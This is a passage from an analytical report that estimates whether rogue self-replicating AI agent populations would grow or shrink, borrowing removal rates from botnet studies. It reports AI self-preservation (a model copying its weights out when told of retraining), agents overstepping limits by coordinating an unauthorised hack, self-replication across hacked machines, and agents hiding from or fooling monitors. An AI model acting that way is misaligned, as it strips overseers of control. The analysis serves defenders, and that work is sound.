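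The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that researchers had seen AI systems resist shutdown only in certain laboratory settings, and that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

Three months later, Palisade Research reported that an agent had copied itself from machine to machine three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers had made the machines vulnerable, left them undefended, and told the agent which ones to attack. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable machines powerful enough to run the model.

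*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported slower spread on a more varied network. In 15 seven-day experiments, an AI-driven worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 vulnerable machines. Counting the original copy, that is an average doubling time of 1.6 days, though growth may have been faster at first and slowed as targets ran out.

Neither experiment measured removal, but each replication rate tells us how quickly defenders would have to act. By the previous section's test, a population stays level when its mean lifetime is 1/*b*:

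| Basis for the replication rate | Doubling time without removal | Mean lifetime at which the population stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade, if every copy kept copying at the same pace | 54 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Guan and colleagues, average over seven days | 1.6 days | 2.3 days |
| The worked case | 30 days | 43 days |

The two laboratory results differ by a factor of about 40, and both probably overstate how fast agents would spread among defended machines. None of the botnet removal rates would stop growth at Palisade's pace, and some but not all would stop it at the worked case's pace.

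Palisade also built a public simulator, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes. The simulator uses the measured copying times and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In one run, a single agent became 13,000 in twelve hours. Palisade calls the simulation an upper limit. The article doesn't mention a removal rate, but adding Mirai's rate of 0.096 a day would only cut the total to about 12,400 over so short a period. Limiting the supply of targets would matter far more, since growth would stop after about nine hours if only 1,000 suitable machines were within reach.

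It isn't clear whether anyone has seen a self-sustaining population of rogue AI agents outside a laboratory. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an expert named O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had released malware that copies itself along with its own language model.

The nearest reported event came later that year, when OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The event shows that large groups of agents can act together without permission. A self-sustaining population would also have to obtain its own computers and replace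 the agents it lost.

### Models that already include removal

No published model of rogue AI agents seems to take its removal rate from botnet measurements. The model closest in form to the growth equation is in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which cites earlier botnet research only to help define what counts as a member of the population.

In their model, *N* agents work together on an attempt to obtain more computers. The attempt takes a time τ and succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a share μ of the agents disappears during each attempt:

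τ d*N*/d*t* = *N* [κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

This is the same subtraction as before, but the replication rate is now κ*p*(*N*)/τ, where *p* rises with *N* because a larger group can search more possibilities and share what it finds. A small group may therefore shrink while a larger group of identical agents grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and μ/κ is 0.20. The population then grows only if it starts with more than about 463 agents. They chose 0.20 as an illustration. Changing it has an enormous effect on the threshold in their formula:

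| μ/κ | Agents needed for growth |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 463 |
| 0.25 | 2,900 |
| 0.30 | 21,000 |

Doubling the loss rate from 0.15 to 0.30 raises the threshold more than 250-fold, and a removal rate borrowed from the wrong botnet could easily be off by much more than a factor of two. The length of an attempt also matters, because this μ is a loss per attempt, not per day. If κ is 1, a loss rate of 0.20 matches Mirai's removal rate when an attempt takes about two days, and Conficker's rate of decline when an attempt takes about five months.

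The thresholds also depend on how much collaboration helps. Crawley and Tanaka found published results for related cybersecurity tasks only for up to 16 agents, and they don't claim to know whether current agent populations are near a threshold.

If agents do depend on collaboration, takedowns could work much better than they did against Mozi. Suppose a population of 2,000 agents needs at least 463 to replace its losses. A takedown that removes 90% leaves 200, so the population dies out without further action. Bots don't need one another's help to infect a new device, so the 10% that survive a takedown can regrow the botnet.

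Wu and colleagues also model recovery, but they define it as an agent's return to safe behaviour. In their model, unsafe behaviour spreads when one agent reads another's work and continues it. When they tested this by giving agents a half-finished harmful task, the agents carried out harmful actions in 40–95% of tests, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. A recovery rate for this process would not measure how fast anyone cleans a computer. *AgentWorm*'s assumed recovery of 5% per cycle likewise applies to hijacked agents that stay in use.

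### What counts as one agent

Botnet studies try to count machines, whereas Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems. They treat a controller and its helpers as one unit if the group acts as one system, and they count a copied file only when it becomes another running system that can help add more systems.

The two counts agree best for an agent that runs its own model on one hacked machine. Cleaning the machine removes the agent, and making another copy requires moving a very large file, about 119 GB for one model Palisade tested.

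Botnet decay rates apply much less well to the agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post about assistants built with the open-source program OpenClaw. About 50 KB of text defines each of these agents, and a company's language model, running elsewhere, does the reasoning. If someone shuts down the agent's server, a saved copy of the text can start the same agent on another server.

If hosting companies shut down each server after a week on average, but the agent restarts elsewhere nine times out of ten, the removal rate is 0.14 a day for servers and only 0.014 a day for agents. In the worked case, the population would halve every six days at the first rate and double every 79 days at the second. A modeller could instead count every restart as a removal followed by a new copy, but then *b* has to include restarts too. The same problem arose with Mozi's identifiers.

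### Who owns the machine and who pays

An infected camera costs its owner almost nothing, which is one reason Mirai could stay on cameras for weeks. A capable AI agent needs much more expensive equipment. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the price of renting a suitable machine at $1–2 an hour (roughly $700–1,400 a month) for the smaller models it tested and $5–8 an hour (roughly $3,600–5,800 a month) for the largest.

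An owner who pays by the hour has a strong reason to investigate. If every owner noticed the next monthly bill and acted at once, agents would last 15 days on average and never more than a month. In the worked case, each agent would make an average of 0.35 copies before its removal, so the population would shrink.

This result depends on nearly every owner being attentive. If one new copy in ten landed on a machine whose owner noticed nothing for a year, the mean lifetime would rise to 50 days, each agent would make an average of 1.16 copies, and the population would grow. Some owners bought their machines, so they have no hourly bill to check. Large data transfers and heavy processor use are also normal at companies that work with AI. An agent that uses a company's model over the internet needs only a small server, possibly a free one, so the server's owner may have even less to notice.

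If an agent pays for its own rented servers, the hosting company has no loss to investigate, and removal may depend on complaints from other people. But the agent has to keep earning or stealing money to pay the bill, so an agent population could shrink even if nobody were trying to remove it. Crawley and Tanaka include exhausted budgets among the losses in their model. Botnets have no equivalent, since bots run on computers that other people pay for.

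A published figure for how long companies take to detect intrusions is closer to the rogue-agent setting than the botnet rates are. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that puts the median at 10 days. If we treat that median as a half-life, the constant removal rate μ is 0.069 a day, and the population in the worked case would halve every 15 days.

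That is probably too optimistic. Defenders can detect an intruder without removing every copy, and the figure includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found. The median also doesn't show how long the longest intrusions lasted.

### Restarts and reinfection

Restarting a device removes Mirai but not QSnatch. This may explain much of the 14-fold difference between their removal rates, which is large enough to reverse the result of the worked case.

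An AI agent could resemble either Mirai or QSnatch. If nothing starts the agent again after a restart, it stops, although its files may stay on the disk. Such an agent might still last longer than Mirai, because companies restart servers less often than households switch off cameras. If the agent runs as a service that starts automatically, QSnatch is the better comparison. However, owners of cloud servers, unlike owners of routers, can delete the whole machine, including its disk, and create a clean one in minutes.

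Whether a machine stays clean after the agent is removed depends on how the agent got in. In a laboratory test, Mirai returned to most devices within an hour because their passwords hadn't changed. The worm built by Guan and colleagues works out a separate attack for each target, so patching one vulnerability still leaves it other ways in. It also used three vulnerabilities that became public after its language model's training had ended. In both cases, removal is closer to the SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model, in which a cleaned machine can be infected again.

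*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that familiar defences would still interrupt this worm. These include isolating infected machines, dividing networks into separate parts, cancelling stolen credentials and installing patches. Several also protect a machine after cleanup, as Mozi's kill switch did. A company with a competent security team might therefore get results closer to the SIR model than a household that reboots its camera would.

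### Whether agents react to removal

Botnet operators already react to removal. Torpig's operators moved their bots to new domains, and Mirai's operators often reinfected a device soon after it restarted. Conficker and the surviving part of Mozi had no operators to respond, so their counts show how the number of infections changes when the malware stays the same for years.

AI agents might change their behaviour without an operator telling them to, though the best evidence for this comes from artificial tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. After training on documents which indicated that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. If agents respond to a threat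 by copying themselves more often, the copying rate *b* is no longer independent of the removal rate μ. In the worked case, a μ of 0.04 would halve the population every 41 days. If the remaining agents doubled their copying rate in response, the population would instead double every 112 days.

Other evidence suggests that agents running on the models of early 2026 would not react strongly to attempts to remove them. METR found that agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an opponent's behaviour than at engineering. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that doesn't notice the threat of removal, or doesn't act on it, would behave more like ordinary malware.

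Agents could also stay quiet on purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that a rogue AI would probably not reveal itself while people were deciding whether to restore computers they had switched off to contain it. Rules that treat a long silence as removal depend on silences being random. If agents are hiding, a falling count of active agents could greatly overstate how many have been removed.

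Even if no agent reacts, selection can lower μ. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that these agents can edit the text that defines them, and the versions best at surviving will leave the most copies. This would resemble the effect of easy and hard hosts in the previous section, except that the agents themselves would differ and pass their differences on to their copies.

Defenders might improve too. Vermeer (2025), as described in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposed an AI agent that hunts rogue agents, and a program that competes with them for computing power, much as Mirai variants competed with each other. Both proposals are hypothetical, but if either worked, decay rates based on cleanup by households and internet providers would be far too low.

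### Whether agents disappear together

Conficker infections seem to have ended mostly one at a time, as separate owners cleaned their machines. Rogue AI agents may have much more in common with one another than those infections did.

Agents that depend on the same model provider or bank account all stop if the provider blocks them or the bank closes the account. *Personality Self-Replicators* treats hosting companies, model providers and payment services as the main places to intervene, and each could remove many agents with one decision. The post also notes that an agent can switch models, and that cryptocurrency may be harder to block than a credit card. If some agents survived in these ways, an intervention would cause a sudden drop in the population followed by a partial recovery.

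The worm built by Guan and colleagues falls between the two extremes. Infected machines with powerful processors run the language model, and weaker ones send them questions. If ten powerful machines each serve nine weaker ones, cleaning those ten would leave all 100 machines unable to plan further attacks. But if defenders miss one of the ten, the weaker machines might switch to it. The researchers designed the worm so that no single removal would halt it.

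The number of cleaned machines would be a poor guide in either case, because the whole population could stop after losing 10% of its machines to cleaning, or recover after losing 90%.

### What defenders could detect

A rogue agent might never show up in a sinkhole or a network telescope. If it runs its own model and takes no orders, it has no command server for defenders to replace. If it chooses its targets using information about them, it may never contact an unused address. Researchers could then have no daily counts to calculate γ from.

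Agents that depend on a commercial model would be much easier to count. Each one has to contact the model provider whenever it needs to reason, so the provider's records would work like a sinkhole. They might be more accurate, because they list accounts as well as internet addresses. But as with Torpig, the count would collapse if the agents switched to another provider, even if none had been removed.

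Hosting companies can also see which servers frequently contact model providers, though many ordinary programs do the same. Security software on company servers might detect agents that run their own models. These methods would miss different agents, just as sinkholes and telescopes miss different bots, and no public project combines their data the way Shadowserver combines reports of infected addresses.

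Rogue agents that are hard to detect would be harder to remove as well as to count. The Dutch and other European providers that quarantined Mirai customers relied on outside reports to identify them, so Mirai's removal rate of 0.18 a day under quarantine can't apply to agents that nobody can detect. The rate of 0.096 a day for customers who received no notice depends less on detection. But much of that removal probably came from people restarting or unplugging household devices such as cameras, so the rate may not apply to agents running on servers.

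### What carries over from botnets

The same accounting applies to rogue AI agents, because the change in any population is additions minus losses. A model of the agent population also needs to keep μ separate from γ and use one definition of removal for both μ and *b*. However, the assumption that the replication rate stays the same as the population grows may not hold for AI agents, since collaboration could raise it.

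Removal rates would probably vary among rogue agents, as they do among infected computers. Agents might occupy hacked company servers, rented machines, forgotten test computers and free accounts, which differ even more than the routers and cameras in a Mirai study. Early removals would come mostly from the easy cases. Reinfection is also likely to matter wherever defenders remove an agent but leave the stolen password working or the security hole open.

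The measured values give little guidance for rogue agents. Rates from following individual infections range from 0.0067 a day for QSnatch to 0.18 for Mirai under quarantine. Across this range, the worked case goes from doubling every 42 days to halving every 4.4 days, so the range doesn't settle whether the population would grow or shrink. There is also no good reason to expect the true rate to fall within it. A vigilant company could remove agents within hours, while agents on a rented server might run for years if the bills are paid and nobody complains.

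Conficker's low decay rate is especially hard to apply to rogue AI agents, because providers put little effort into cleaning up a botnet that nobody controlled. A rogue AI population would probably attract more attention than Conficker did if people knew about it, and less if they didn't.

### Better data for the removal rate

Several kinds of existing records would be closer to the problem:

| Data | Agents it would fit best | What to measure | Main weakness |
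|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies' abuse records | Agents on rented servers | Time from rental to shutdown | Leave out servers that nobody reports |
| Cryptojacking on cloud servers | Agents on hacked servers | Time from break-in to removal | Mining may be easier to notice than an agent's work |
| Stolen keys to AI services | Agents using someone else's model account | Time from first misuse to cancellation | The thief may have other keys |
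| Investigations of company break-ins | Agents inside company networks | Time from entry to full removal | Include only intrusions that someone found |
| Authorised tests inside AI companies | Rogue deployments on a company's own computers | Time until staff notice and stop the agents | Staff may know that a test is under way |

Cryptojacking is the use of hacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. Crawley and Tanaka mention it as a precedent for agents that take over computing resources. It is a better comparison than Mirai because the intruder wants processing power, which the owner pays for.

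Botnets could supply some of the hosting data. Criminals often rent the servers that control their bots, so the lifetime of a control server may be a better guide to rogue agents than the lifetime of a bot. Researchers can extract the addresses of these servers from captured malware, and they would find some servers that nobody had reported to the hosting company. They would still need a reliable rule for deciding when a server is no longer running, because live servers often fail to answer probes, as in *BotScan*.

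Authorised tests could directly measure the removal of rogue agents. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. METR says monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. A similar test could record how long each unauthorised process lasted as well as whether anyone caught it. Crawley and Tanaka also recommend measuring how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents.

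Any such study should follow every case from its start, including those that never end, and report the mean lifetime or at least the share remaining after several months. If μ is constant and removals are independent, 100 observed removals would give μ a standard error of about 10%. If those removals came from ten providers that each shut down ten servers at once, the error would be about 32%, because the study would have observed only ten independent decisions.
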